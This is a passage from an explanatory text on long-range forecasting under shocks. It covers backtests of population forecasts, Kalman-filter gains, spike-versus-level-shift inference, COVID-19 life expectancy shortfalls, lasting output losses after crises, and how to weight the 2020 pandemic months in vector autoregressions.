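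The outcomes used to test a forecast are themselves uncertain. Keilman (1998), in *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?*, notes that China's 1953 census added 100 million people to the estimated world population, and that Nigeria's 1991 census counted 88 million people instead of the expected 123 million. A forecast can look wrong because its starting population was wrong. A probabilistic forecast for France, for example, started in 2003 with almost 500,000 people too few. Keilman scored it with a formula that divides the squared error by the forecast's variance. Its score for 2005 was 49.6, but would have been 5.2 with the correct starting population.

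Tests of probabilistic population forecasts are still rare. In the Netherlands, the actual population was outside the intervals of two such forecasts for several years until 2011 and then moved back inside, so whether the intervals look wide enough depends on the year of the check. In Norway, forecasts from 1996 and 2003 were both too low from about 2005, mainly because far more workers than expected arrived from countries that had just joined the European Union. The outcome was more than one standard deviation from the centre of the 2003 forecast in every year from 2004 to 2019. Alho and Keilman (2026), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Probabilistic Population Forecasts*, found that a Norwegian forecast for 2003–2023 was consistently less accurate for migration than for births or deaths. They count only about 25 years of such data, so nobody has yet tested a 50-year probabilistic population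 forecast against its outcome.

### Past errors as a guide to future width

If forecasters keep making errors of about the same size, the simplest way to set an interval's width is to put the distribution of past errors around the new forecast. The National Research Council did this for the UN's 1998 forecast, using errors from four earlier rounds. The table shows the median width of its 95% intervals, as a percentage of the central forecast.

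| Forecast | Intervals from past errors | UN low to high |
|---|---|---|
| 13 large countries, 10 years | 8.8% | 3.0% |
| The same countries, 50 years | 73% | 31% |
| 10 regions, 50 years | 45% | 32% |
| World, 50 years | 22% | 32% |

The UN range was less than half as wide as the record suggested it should be for single countries, but it was too wide for the world. With small adjustments, the panel's interval for world population in 2050 was 7.9 to 10.9 billion.

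The main argument for this method is that past errors include everything that went wrong, such as bad data, a poor model or mistaken judgement. Intervals from a model usually leave out some of these.

Intervals based on the past record can be too wide or too narrow if that record was unusually volatile or unusually calm. In the Middle East, sudden migration and abrupt falls in fertility had produced such large forecast errors that the upper limit for 50 years ahead was more than three times the central forecast. If the region becomes calmer, this interval will be far too wide. Norway had the opposite problem. Its 2003 forecasters deliberately matched their ranges to the past volatility of births, deaths and migration, but that past did not include the opening of the labour market to Eastern Europe.

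The direction of past errors is an even weaker guide. All the early forecasts for 2000 were too high, but in nearly every UN revision from 2010 to 2022, the population had grown more since the last update than the UN had expected, according to *World population is growing faster than we thought*, an analysis by the campaign group The Overpopulation Project. A forecaster who had responded to the early errors by lowering later forecasts would have made these underestimates larger. Thomas, Syse and colleagues (2022) found in *Assessing the Accuracy of National Population Projections* that Norway's life expectancy forecasts were consistently too low, whereas its fertility errors became systematic only after 2009.

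The record of forecast errors is also short. The panel had at most four errors per country at each horizon and none beyond 30 years, so its 50-year intervals are extrapolations. It explicitly assumed business as usual and excluded catastrophes such as a global nuclear war.

Past errors are still a better basis for ordinary uncertainty than low and high variants without probabilities, because past errors showed that the UN's country ranges were much too narrow. But they can support a stated probability only if the next decades are about as eventful as the period the errors come from. *Can We Rely on Projections of the Immigrant Population?* (Keilman 2023) states a similar condition for its forecast for Norway, which assumes that variation will resemble that of the past twenty years. The forecast's 80% interval for 2060 is 5.50 to 6.77 million people. If its distribution is roughly normal,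 it implies about a 95% chance that the official low-to-high range of 5.18 to 7.09 million will contain the outcome. However, the forecast assumes larger variances for 2022–2026 because of COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine.

### What can still be tested

Testing intervals on many countries adds evidence when the countries' forecast errors are mostly independent. In the UN forecasts that the National Research Council studied, errors of countries in the same region had an average correlation of only 0.15. Tests across many countries, such as the life-expectancy test of shock terms, can therefore provide good evidence about ordinary errors, but much less about shocks that hit all countries at once.

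Tests at short horizons can show whether intervals widen at the right speed. In Lunsford and West's backtest, coverage from the model with independent years fell from 50% at 10 years to 42% at 25 for returning series, which suggests that departures from the average last longer than the model allows. Coverage from the random walk was already 95% at 10 years and rose further, so its intervals widen too fast. A model that does badly at 10 years and worse at 25 is a poor choice for 50. Good results at 10 years are much weaker evidence than bad ones, because random walks with fixed and wandering drift give nearly the same ten-year interval.

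A forecaster can also lengthen the record by testing simple rules instead of published forecasts. One such rule, that each country's population keeps growing at its current rate, can be applied from any past year with data. The National Research Council reports that the rule's errors for countries were about a third larger than those of UN and World Bank forecasts, so it gives somewhat wide but usable intervals. For the world total, the rule's errors were nine times as large, so it is useless there.

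For rare shocks, the best remaining option is a stress case, a forecast that starts just before a known disaster, such as in 1913, 1928 or 1938. Stress cases show how far outside the interval the outcome would have fallen, but they cannot measure coverage, since the forecaster picks the starting years because of what followed.

The imaginary country shows why this is worth doing. Suppose that permanent losses of 20 points actually have a 2% chance of arriving each year. The 90% interval for year 50 is 72 to 128 without a jump term and 34 to 120 with one. A 90% interval is penalized 20 points for each point by which the outcome falls outside it. The table gives the average scores.

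| Losses in the 50 years | Share of windows | Score without jump term | Score with jump term |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 71 | 107 |
| One | 37% | 127 | 88 |
| Two | 19% | 340 | 96 |
| Average over all windows | 100% | 199 | 109 |

A backtest with one 50-year window has a 36% chance of containing no loss, in which case it would usually favour an interval that ignores the real risk of one. A stress case with two losses shows how badly that interval performs when losses occur. How much weight to give the stress case still depends on the estimated frequency of losses, which can't be determined from one window without any.

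## Telling a temporary shock from a lasting one

When a new shock arrives, the forecaster must decide how much to revise the forecast. Suppose income in the imaginary country has just come in 10 points below its expected path. The right cut to the 50-year forecast could be nothing after a spike, 10 points after a level shift, or much more after a trend break. Chen and Liu's proof means that the forecaster cannot identify the type of shock from the latest reading, so the first revision depends on what the forecaster assumed before the shock.

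### How far a surprise moves the estimate

The simplest model for this problem is a level observed with noise. An example is income after subtracting the expected 2 points of growth a year, which keeps the series flat in ordinary times. Each year's reading is the true level plus noise that lasts only that year. The true level also takes a random, permanent step each year. The forecaster sees only the readings.

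The usual way to estimate the level is the Kalman filter, an algorithm that the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It repeats the same calculation each year:

gain = *P* / (*P* + noise variance)

new estimate = old estimate + gain × surprise

next year's *P* = (1 − gain) × *P* + level variance

The surprise is the reading minus the old estimate. *P* is the variance of the forecaster's error about the level just before the reading arrives, and the level variance is the variance of the yearly steps. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, and so a variance of 9, and the level variance is 0.9, *P* settles at 3.33 after a long record. The gain is then 3.33/(3.33 + 9), or 0.27, so the forecaster treats 27% of any surprise as a real change in the level.

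The gain in a long record depends only on the ratio of the level variance to the noise variance. Shephard (2013), in *Martingale unobserved component models*, gives the formula. With *q* for the ratio,

gain = *p*/(*p* + 1), where *p* = (*q* + √(*q*² + 4*q*))/2

When the ratio is zero, the gain is zero and the model is a fixed line, so every shock is a spike. As the ratio grows without limit, the gain approaches 1 and the model approaches a random walk, in which every shock is a level shift. The table shows how many points the estimate falls after a reading 10 points below it.

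| Ratio | Fall in the first year | Fall after five years if the loss stays | Fall still left one year later if the loss was a spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 9.9 | 2.4 |

A low ratio limits how much a temporary spike moves the forecast, but it also makes the forecast slow to adjust to a lasting loss. Shephard measures the speed of adjustment by how long a reading's weight takes to fall to a tenth of its original value. This takes about 23 years at a ratio of 0.01, about 7 years at 0.1 and about 2 years at 1.

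The weakness is that the forecaster fixes the ratio before the shock, usually by fitting it to ordinary years, so the gain is the same for a surprise of 1 point as for a surprise of 10. The formula for *P* does not contain the surprise either, so the interval is the same width after the worst year on record as before it, even though such a year gives the forecaster good reason to be less sure of the level.

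### When one bad year changes the growth rate

The gain matters much more if the forecaster is tracking growth. The random walk with a wandering drift also has a level observed with noise, but here the level is the growth rate. Its steps had a standard deviation of 0.2 points and the yearly noise had one of 2 points, so the ratio of their variances is 0.04/4, or 0.01, and the gain is 0.095.

Growth of −8 points instead of 2 therefore lowers the estimated drift by 0.95 points a year. Over 50 years this takes 48 points off the forecast, on top of the 10 already lost, so forecast income falls by 44%. Even if growth immediately returns to 2 points a year, the estimated drift is still 0.35 points too low ten years later. A forecaster who thought the shock was a level shift would have lowered the forecast by less than 10%.

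Some forecasters limit this effect by tying the estimate to a long-run average. Donker van Heel and Shephard (2025), in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family*, derive an updating rule with one setting for how quickly old readings lose weight and another for how strongly the long-run average pulls on the estimate. If the second setting gives the average half the weight, a permanent 10-point fall in the readings eventually lowers the estimate by only 5 points. This protects the estimate against spikes, but also keeps it from fully reflecting a lasting change unless the forecaster revises the average too.

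### Letting the gain change

Shephard's solution lets the ratio vary over time. It runs a thousand or more Kalman filters in parallel, each with its own history of ratios. It copies the filters that predict new readings well and drops the others, so the gain rises after a run of surprises in the same direction. Shephard applied it to quarterly US inflation.

He also shows that the gain depends on changes in volatility rather than its level. Suppose a crisis makes both the noise and the level steps three times as large as before. The ratio is still 0.1, but the gain drops from 0.27 to 0.12 in the first year, because the estimate from the calm years is much more precise than the new reading, and then climbs back. In Shephard's model the ratio changes from year to year, mostly in modest steps, so the model suits a gradual change in a series better than a sudden catastrophe.

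Another approach is to replace the normal curve with a distribution that allows for rare, extreme errors. Statisticians often use Student's *t*, which is bell-shaped with heavy tails. A version simple enough to follow by hand might give the noise a standard deviation of 15 points in 2% of years and 3 points in the rest. An extreme reading is then more likely to be noise than a change in the level, so the forecaster should largely ignore it.

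The forecaster could just as well assume that the readings are always about as accurate as usual, but that in 2% of years the level shifts by an amount with a standard deviation of 15 points. The table compares how far the estimate falls under this assumption and under the ordinary filter, for a ratio of 0.1 in normal years.

| Reading below the estimate | Ordinary filter | Rare wild readings | Rare large steps in the level |
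|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 points | 2.7 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 15 points | 4.1 | 0.4 | 14.1 |

The three models agree after a 5-point surprise. After a 15-point surprise, one forecaster concludes that the level has barely changed, while another concludes that almost all of the loss is permanent. If the record contains no earlier event of that size, it provides hardly any evidence for choosing between these conclusions.

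Heavy tails are more clearly useful when the forecaster is tracking growth. If growth has five times its usual noise in 2% of years, growth of −8 lowers the estimated drift by only 0.05 points, compared with 0.95 without heavy tails. The forecast for 50 years ahead falls by 12 points instead of 58. The smaller revision is sensible after a single terrible year, because a lasting change in the growth rate would show up in later years too.

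### Weighing a spike against a level shift

A forecaster can give each of several explanations for a shock a probability instead of choosing one. Harrison and Stevens (1976), in *Bayesian Forecasting*, proposed a mixture model that does this. It allows four possibilities in each period: nothing unusual has happened, the reading is a one-off, the level has shifted, or the growth rate has changed. A separate Kalman filter follows each possibility, and each new reading changes the probabilities of the four possibilities according to how well each filter predicted it. The number of possible histories multiplies by four each period, so Harrison and Stevens merge those that differ only in the more distant past.

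The calculation is short with only two explanations. Suppose income fell 10 points below its old path, the forecaster gives a spike and a level shift even odds, and the noise in each reading is 3 points. If the next reading is 9 points below the old path, it is 3 standard deviations from what a spike predicts and a third of one from what a level shift predicts. The odds in favour of a level shift are

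exp(9²/18) / exp(1²/18) = exp(80/18) ≈ 85

or 85 to 1. A reading 5 points below is equally far from both predictions, so the odds remain even. At 7 points below they are 9 to 1 for a level shift, and at 3 points below they are 9 to 1 for a spike.

These figures treat the lasting loss as exactly 10 points, although the first reading was noisy too. If the forecaster allows for that noise, a second reading 9 points below gives 62 to 1 in favor of a lasting loss and one 5 points below gives 1.4 to 1, so the conclusion is the same. Noisier data weaken the evidence much more. With noise of 6 points, even a second reading 10 points below gives only 4 to 1.

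The comparison can also mislead if the true shape is not on the list. Suppose 70% of the loss carries over from each year to the next, as in Chen and Liu's formula. Ignoring noise, the next four readings are then 7, 4.9, 3.4 and 2.4 points below the old path. The odds favour a level shift by 9 to 1 after the first of these readings, 8 to 1 after the second and only 1.4 to 1 after the third. After the fourth, they favour a spike by 12 to 1. The forecaster is first confident of a level shift and later of a spike, but the loss is neither. Liu and Zhou's fading curve avoids this by including gradual recovery among the possible shapes.

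### What the open question does to the interval

While it is unclear whether a shock is temporary or lasting, the forecast distribution should weight each possible outcome by its probability. With even odds between a spike and a level shift, the centre of the forecast for 50 years ahead falls by 5 points. The variance rises by only 25, from the 200 that yearly noise produces in the random walk with a known drift, so the standard deviation goes from 14 to 15 points.

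A small chance of slower growth has a much larger effect. Suppose the forecaster gives a 45% chance to full recovery, 45% to a lasting 10-point loss and 10% to a lasting loss with growth 1 point a year lower from then on. In the last case, income is 60 points below the old path after 50 years. Adding the shock raises the variance of the 50-year forecast by 295 and the standard deviation from 14 to 22 points. For the long run, telling a spike from a level shift therefore matters less than judging whether growth has slowed, and it is also easier.

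### Dating the change

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) estimates the time since the last change. Its algorithm gives a probability to every possible length of the current stretch, from zero up. Each year the stretch either continues or, with a small probability that the forecaster chooses, ends and a new one begins at a new level. The forecast averages over all the lengths, weighted by their probabilities, so readings from before a probable change lose weight together, rather than gradually with age as in the Kalman filter.

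Suppose the chance of a lasting change in level is 2% a year, the noise is 3 points, and a new level typically lies about 15 points from the old one in either direction. After a reading 10 points below the old path, the probability that the level has just changed is 46%. That probability rises to 97% if the next reading is 9 points below the old path, and falls to 4% if the next reading is back on it.

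The assumed yearly chance of a change has a large effect at first. If it is 0.2% instead of 2%, the probability that the level has changed is only 8% after the first reading, but it rises to 83% after a second reading 9 points low. So for a level shift that is large compared with the noise, two forecasters who assume very different chances will nearly agree within a year or two. This version of the method has no separate category for spikes, so it treats a one-year loss as unusually bad noise or as two changes in quick succession.

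### Using what the forecaster knows about the event

The methods so far use only the numbers in the series, but a forecaster usually knows that a war has begun or a bank has failed. Box and Tiao (1975), in *Intervention Analysis with Applications to Economic and Environmental Problems*, showed how to add such knowledge to a model. The analyst supplies the date of the event and a shape for its effect, such as a one-period pulse, a permanent step or a gradual approach to a new level, and estimates the size from the data. Box and Tiao applied the method to ozone in Los Angeles after changes that included a new rule on petrol, and to US inflation after the price controls of the early 1970s. In both cases they had plenty of data from before and after the event, whereas a forecaster working just after a shock has little data from after it.

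West and Harrison's textbook *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Models* describes how a forecaster can intervene in a running forecast by changing the variances for one year and then restoring them. In the example with a ratio of 0.1, a forecaster who believes the crisis has damaged the economy can raise the standard deviation of that year's level step from about 1 point to 9. The gain becomes 0.90, and a 10-point fall lowers the estimate by 9 points. A forecaster who believes the crisis has only distorted the reading can instead raise the standard deviation of its noise from 3 points to 9. The gain becomes 0.04, and the same fall lowers the estimate by 0.4 points.

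A forecaster can be right to intervene before a second reading arrives. *Life expectancy changes since COVID-19* (Schöley, Aburto and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Dutch famine of 1944–45, the Hunger Winter, lowered life expectancy in the Netherlands by 5.7 years in 1945. By 1946 it was back at its pre-war level. A forecaster who knew in the summer of 1945 that people had died because food could not reach them, and that it now could, had good grounds for calling the loss temporary. The cause of an economic crisis is seldom so clear, and the gains of 0.90 and 0.04 show how much the result depends on the forecaster's interpretation of events.

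### Slower growth takes decades to confirm

Suppose growth in the imaginary country has dropped from 2 points a year to 1.5. After *n* years, the average growth rate has a standard error of 2/√*n* points. A forecaster who wants the 0.5-point difference to equal two standard errors needs a standard error of 0.25, and so has to wait

*n* = (2/0.25)² = 64 years

This calculation assumes the forecaster knew the old growth rate exactly. If the forecaster estimated it from 100 years of data, the estimate has its own standard error of 0.2 points, and the wait becomes 178 years. In either case, the observed difference has only about an even chance of reaching two standard errors by then. For a larger fall of 1 point a year, the wait is 16 years if the old rate is known and 19 if it is estimated.

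Mixture models cannot speed this up much, because the evidence accumulates slowly however the forecaster weighs it. If the forecaster starts with even odds between the old growth rate and the slower one, and growth then averages exactly 1.5% a year, the odds in favour of the slower rate are 1.4 to 1 after ten years and 7 to 1 after 64. Growing half a point less each year leaves income 22% lower after 50 years than it would otherwise have been.

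Waiting for confirmation is therefore a poor rule for long-range forecasts. A forecaster who keeps the old growth rate until the data rule it out will almost always keep it for the whole horizon. It is better to give slower growth a probability from the start, based on what followed similar shocks elsewhere, and to update that probability as data arrive.

### The old level and the old path

A reported "recovery" often means only that a series has returned to its value before the shock, not to its old path. After a 10-point level shift in the imaginary country, income falls 8 points in the first year and then grows 2 points a year. Four years later it is back at its pre-shock level but still 10 points below its old path. Income can pass its old peak after a spike, a level shift or even a trend break, so passing it does not show which of these occurred.

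Life expectancy after the first two years of COVID-19 shows the difference. For 29 countries, most of them in Europe, Schöley and colleagues measured both the change since 2019 and the shortfall from the level expected if the 2015–2019 trend in death rates had continued. The table shows the 2021 results for six of these countries, in months of life expectancy.

| Country | Compared with 2019 | Compared with the expected path |
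|---|---|---|
| Norway | +1.7 | −2.4 |
| Sweden | −0.1 | −4.9 |
| France | −1.2 | −4.5 |
| Belgium | −1.2 | −6.8 |
| United States | −28.2 | −33.0 |
| Bulgaria | −43.0 | −46.2 |

Belgium, France, Sweden and Switzerland had regained their 2019 levels after large losses in 2020, but all 29 countries were below their expected paths. In each row, the loss measured against the expected path is 3 to 6 months larger than the loss measured against 2019, because two normal years would have added that much. Norway had a loss only against its expected path, while the choice of measure makes little difference for Bulgaria.

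The distinction mattered less in earlier crises because the shocks were larger. During the First World War and the influenza of 1918, life expectancy fell by 22.7 years in Italy and 16.5 years in France, and most countries regained their pre-crisis levels within one or two years. A few years of missed progress are small compared with such losses, so a country that returned to its old level had also returned most of the way to its old path.

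Schöley and colleagues found the same quick recovery after most twentieth-century wars and influenza epidemics. The main exception is Russia and the Eastern Bloc, where life expectancy stagnated from the 1960s, dropped sharply around 1990 and regained its earlier levels only in this century. They attribute the difference to the fact that epidemics and wars end, whereas the eastern crisis came from lasting problems such as smoking and alcohol, which the health systems failed to control.

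COVID-19 has so far followed neither pattern. Dowd, Schöley and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary shock or lasting scar?*, extended the comparison to 2024 and to 34 high-income countries. Life expectancy was still below the expected path in 31 of them. In some countries the shortfall was largest in 2020 and then shrank gradually. In others, including the United States and Bulgaria, it peaked in 2021 and then shrank more sharply. Others, including Norway and Japan, lost little at first but had relatively small shortfalls from 2022 that persisted through 2024. Elsewhere the shortfall was modest throughout but did not go away.

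Any method that looks for one sudden drop would miss the late group. In Norway, life expectancy rose by 2 months in 2020, so a mixture model or a change-point algorithm would have found no shock that year. When the shortfall became visible, it was small and gradual, like the trend break that takes decades to confirm.

Life expectancy has returned to its pre-pandemic level sooner in some places than in others. US life expectancy reached a record 79 years in 2024 (LAist, *US life expectancy hits a new high*), while California's was still 0.86 years below its 2019 value (California Policy Lab, *The Failure of Life Expectancy to Fully Rebound to Prepandemic Levels*, 2025). The national record does not show whether US life expectancy is back on its earlier trend.

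The result for 31 of 34 countries is far too lopsided to come from independent chance variation in each country, but it depends on the path life expectancy was expected to follow. Life expectancy was already rising more slowly in many rich countries before 2020, and a further slowdown unrelated to the pandemic would produce much the same shortfalls. Dowd, deputy director of the Oxford demography centre LCDS, calls a lasting scar a possibility in the centre's summary. Five years of data are not enough to tell a slow recovery from a permanent loss or slower progress, and each implies a different forecast for 2070.

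### How much of an economic loss comes back

*Growth Dynamics* (Cerra and Saxena, 2008) examined a large set of countries at all levels of income and found no significant rebound in output after financial crises or most political crises, and a partial one after civil wars. In the terms used here, a financial crisis is therefore a level shift. Economists had long thought of a recession as a temporary dip below a trend, followed by unusually fast growth until the economy was back on it.

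Ten years later, Cerra and Saxena (2018) returned to the question in *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions*. They put the lasting loss of output at 5% for a balance-of-payments crisis, in which a country runs short of foreign currency, 10% for a banking crisis and 15% for both together. Using data for 1974–2012, they found lasting losses after every type of recession, including mild ones. Growth returned to its old rate without first speeding up to recover the lost output.

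Cerra and Saxena argue that the output lost in a crisis is not just a return to normal from an unsustainable high, because countries do not typically have a growth boom beforehand. Their 2008 results for financial crises also held up when they tested whether slowdowns were causing the crises instead of the other way round. The direction of cause matters less to a forecaster than to a policymaker, since output stays low after crises in either case.

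They also warn that a forecaster who measures recovery against a path estimated partly from the crisis years will find a recovery whether or not one happened. Economists often estimate potential output, the level an economy can sustain, by smoothing actual output. When output falls and stays low, the smoothed line bends down too, even for the years before the crisis. Estimates made after 2008 therefore showed most advanced economies far above their potential in 2007, though there had been no sign of overheating at the time. In the United States, the gap between actual and potential output closed largely because economists lowered their estimate of potential.

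Forecasters have made the opposite mistake of expecting a return to the pre-shock path. *Financial Crises, Investment Slumps, and Slow Recoveries* (Cerra, Hakamada and Lama, 2021) reports that recovery after the 2008 crisis was much slower than most forecasting agencies had expected. *The Global Economic Recovery 10 Years After the 2008 Financial Crisis* (Chen, Mrkaic and Nabar, 2019) found persistent losses even in countries that had no banking crisis, and pointed to weak investment as one of the main reasons.

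### Disasters that are half permanent

Nakamura and colleagues, who found that countries recover about half of the fall in consumption after a disaster, model the temporary and lasting parts of the fall separately. In their model, log consumption is the sum of a potential level, a disaster gap and noise. A disaster can lower the potential level permanently, and it can also open a gap below that level that closes over the following years. Each country is either in a disaster or in normal times, and a disaster has an 83.5% chance of continuing into the next year. The average disaster therefore lasts about six years, though half last four years or less.

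During a disaster, the temporary shock averages 11.1% a year and the permanent one 2.5% a year. The Great Depression in the United States was close to the average disaster, with a fall of 26% and a lasting loss of 14%.

The lasting effect of a disaster varies widely around the average. The Second World War permanently lowered French consumption by about 7%, which is typical of European countries in the data. For South Korea, the model treats that war and the Korean War as one disaster from 1940 to 1960, with a permanent loss of 48%. The permanent shock in each disaster year has a standard deviation of 12.1%, nearly five times its mean. If a disaster lasts six years and the yearly shocks are independent, the lasting loss averages 15 log points, with a standard deviation of 30, so consumption ends up higher than it would otherwise have been in about three disasters out of ten. Nakamura and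 colleagues deliberately allow for this because a crisis can force reforms that help a country later.

For a 50-year forecast, this variation matters more than the average loss. Suppose the imaginary country has a 2% chance each year of a disaster, with an average permanent loss of 15 points. If every disaster caused exactly that loss, disasters would add 221 to the variance in year 50. If the losses had a standard deviation of 30 points, disasters would add 1,120.

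Nakamura and colleagues' result looks more hopeful than Cerra and Saxena's, but the two samples differ. Most of the disasters that Nakamura and colleagues identified happened during the world wars and the Depression, which Cerra and Saxena's 2008 data leave out because they begin in 1960. Wars destroy buildings and divert spending, but buildings can be rebuilt and spending can return to its earlier uses. The partial rebound that Cerra and Saxena found after civil wars fits this explanation.

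The estimate of one half also depends on an assumption about growth after 1945. Many countries grew very fast for about 25 years, and Nakamura and colleagues treat this as a higher trend rate. They use separate rates before 1946, from 1946 to 1972 and since 1973. Some of that growth may have been recovery from the war. If so, countries regained more than half of their losses, but more slowly than the model allows.

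### Borrowing from similar past shocks

Evidence of this kind can supply the starting odds for a mixture model. Suppose a banking crisis has just lowered income by 10 points, and the forecaster concludes from Cerra and Saxena's work that a lasting loss is nine times as likely as a spike. With noise of 3 points, a next reading 5 points below the old path fits both explanations equally well, so the odds stay at 9 to 1. A reading 3 points below would bring them to about even. If the same drop followed a famine and the forecaster started with a spike nine times as likely as a lasting loss, the reading would have to be about 7 points below to make the two equally likely.

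Lin and Eck (2020), in *Minimizing post-shock forecasting error through aggregation of outside information*, work out when estimates from similar shocks in other series improve a forecast. They consider a series that has just suffered a shock whose effect is not yet visible in the data. The forecaster estimates the effect of a similar shock in each of several other series and adds the average to the forecast. The average can be simple, or it can give more weight to precise estimates or to series whose circumstances most resemble the present case. In one simulation, the true effect was 9.21 and the average from 40 other series was 10.22.

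Adjusting a forecast by the average effect of similar shocks lowers the expected squared error if the variance of that average is smaller than the square of the typical effect. Suppose similar shocks lower income by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the forecaster has five independent cases. The variance of their average is 100/5, or 20, which is less than 10², or 100, so the adjustment reduces the typical error from 14 points to 11. If the average effect were only 3 points with the same spread, its square would be 9, which is less than 20, and the adjustment would make the forecast worse.

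Lin and Eck tested the method on the share price of the oil company ConocoPhillips, which suffered a large shock on March 9, 2020. The adjusted forecasts were much better than the unadjusted one, but the adjustment applies only to the first reading after the shock. A long-range forecaster would also have to estimate from past shocks how much of the loss remains after ten or twenty years, and few series have enough years after a shock without other disturbances to show this.

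The method also requires that past and present shocks come from the same distribution, and that the other series are independent of the one being forecast. Both conditions are hard to meet in a pandemic, because countries hit at the same time are not independent of one another and earlier epidemics happened in very different populations. In 2020, a forecaster who relied on 1918 would have expected life expectancy to recover within two years, while one who relied on the Eastern Bloc would have expected recovery to take decades. The shortfalls in 2024 rule out the first forecast for most rich countries, but they have not lasted long enough to support the second.

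## What to do with the shock years when re-estimating the model

Forecasters re-estimate their models as new figures arrive, so a shock can influence the estimates long after they have judged whether its effects will last. For decades, nearly every economic and demographic series they use will include 2020. One extreme year can change both the average growth rate that a model projects and its estimate of ordinary noise. The forecaster can treat such a year as ordinary data, drop it, give it less weight, or model the shock as a separate component added to the ordinary movements.

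### One bad year, four treatments

Suppose that after 100 ordinary years, the imaginary country's income falls by 8 points in a year, leaving it 10 points below its old path. The table shows how each treatment of that year affects a random walk with drift estimated from the record.

| Treatment of the bad year | Estimated growth | Centre in year 50, compared with the old path | Half-width of 90% interval next year | Half-width in year 50 |
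|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 1.90 | 15 below | 3.7 | 32 |
| Dropped | 2.00 | 10 below | 3.3 | 28 |
| Weighted down | 2.00 | 10 below | 9.9 | 31 |
| Separate layer that halves each year | 2.00 | On the path | 3.3 | 28 |

Treating the bad year as ordinary data lowers estimated average growth by a tenth of a point. Over 50 years this takes 5 points off forecast income, on top of the 10 already lost. Treating the year this way also raises the standard deviation of growth to 2.2, which widens the forecast interval in both directions at every horizon.

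Dropping the shock year leaves the estimates of growth and noise unchanged, but the forecast still includes the 10-point loss because it starts from today's lower income.

The third row assumes that the noise was five times its usual size in the bad year and that the excess halves every year. The bad year then gets 1/25 of the normal weight in the average, which has almost the same effect as dropping it. But next year's noise is still three times its normal size, so the interval for that year is three times as wide. By year 50 the difference in width is small.

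The separate layer assumes that the loss fades, so the central forecast returns to its pre-shock path. The forecast interval is no wider than before the shock because this version treats the fading as certain.

None of the four treatments includes the chance of another such year. A forecaster who drops the bad year from the growth record should still enter it in the record of shocks. With the formula for sparse records and the Jeffreys prior, the chance of at least one event in the next 50 years rises from 18% after 100 years with no event to 45% after an event in year 101.

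### Weighting the pandemic months

Economists had to decide how to treat shock months in the spring of 2020. The US unemployment rate rose by 10 percentage points in April alone, to 14.7%, about a hundred times its typical monthly change. *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020* (Lenza and Primiceri, 2020) proposes keeping such months in the data but giving them less weight.

Their model is a vector autoregression, which predicts each of several series from the recent past of all of them. It uses monthly US data on employment, unemployment, consumption and prices from December 1988 to May 2020, and each prediction draws on the previous 13 months. Lenza and Primiceri multiply the usual size of the model's surprises by a factor. The factor is 1 until February 2020 and takes a separate value in each of March, April and May. After that it shrinks towards 1:

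factor *j* months after May = 1 + (May factor − 1) × ρ^*j*

To estimate the model, they divide each month's data by that month's factor and then use standard methods. A month with a factor of 10 therefore counts for a hundredth of an ordinary month. They can also estimate the factors from the data, because all the series had extreme surprises in the same months. The most likely values were about 17 for March 2020, 70 for April and 20 for May, so April counted for about 1/4,900 of an ordinary month.

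Data ending in May contained no information about the speed of the decay, ρ, so Lenza and Primiceri assumed that the factor's excess over 1 would most likely shrink by 20% a month. At that rate, a factor of 20 in May would fall to 16 in June, 5 in December and 2.3 the following May.

They compared this method with two simpler ones. Treating the three months as ordinary data gave explosive results, meaning that the predicted effects of a surprise in unemployment kept growing, even though the data covered more than 30 years. Dropping the three months gave estimated effects very similar to those from the weighted model, and they concluded that this may be acceptable for estimating the coefficients.

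Lenza and Primiceri took the consensus forecast of June 2020, in which unemployment fell to 9% by the end of that year and 7% by the end of 2021, and used the model to forecast the other series given that path. Without the pandemic months, the model gave ranges for consumption that they thought were probably too narrow. The weighted model gave wider ranges and a faster rebound. They wrote that dropping the data "vastly underestimates uncertainty", but in the published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (Lenza and Primiceri, 2022), they softened this to "may underestimate uncertainty".

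The softer wording fits the evidence better. The 2020 comparison showed that one range was wider than the other, but no outcomes were available to show which was right. The extra width also came entirely from the assumed decay.

That assumption matters even more for a long-range forecast. Suppose that every surprise has a permanent effect, as in a random walk. With a factor of 20 in May 2020 and a 20% monthly decay, the additional variance after May equals the variance of about 66 ordinary years. More of the variance in a 50-year forecast made then would come from the first two years than from the other 48. With a 50% monthly decay, the additional variance equals that of only 13 ordinary years. Two years later the factor would be close to 1 under either assumption, and a new forecast would contain almost none of this additional variance.

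### Were the ranges too narrow or too wide?

Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, tested the simplest method. They used an unchanged model of 11 US series that they had built years earlier and ended the estimation data in January 2020. They published forecasts every month from April 2020 to August 2021 and compared them with the median forecast from a survey of professional forecasters.

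The model did badly in the second quarter of 2020. In April the data did not yet show how deep the downturn would be, and by June the forecasts were too pessimistic. The coefficients came from calm years and implied that any loss would last a long time, but the forecast started from the collapse. This problem arises however a forecaster estimates the coefficients. If 90% of a gap carries over from month to month, a 15-point fall in employment still lowers the forecast for a year later by about 4 points.

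Schorfheide and Song recommend dropping March to June 2020 and using all later data. From July 2020 their model did about as well as the professional forecasters. They also tried Lenza and Primiceri's weighting, which gave similar central forecasts but unreasonably wide intervals, because the estimated volatility decayed slowly.

Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, looked for a method that would also work for shocks other than COVID-19. They started from a standard model in which volatility changes a little each month and the changes last. That model adapts to calmer or rougher periods, but after a single terrible month it predicts high volatility for years. They therefore added two kinds of temporary disturbance. In a large outlier, a series becomes between 2 and 20 times as volatile for one month. Smaller and more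 frequent disturbances come from a heavy-tailed distribution. Each series has its own outliers, whereas Lenza and Primiceri apply one factor to all series. The difference matters because, in April 2020, US payroll employment fell by about 15% while real income rose by about 12% because of government payments.

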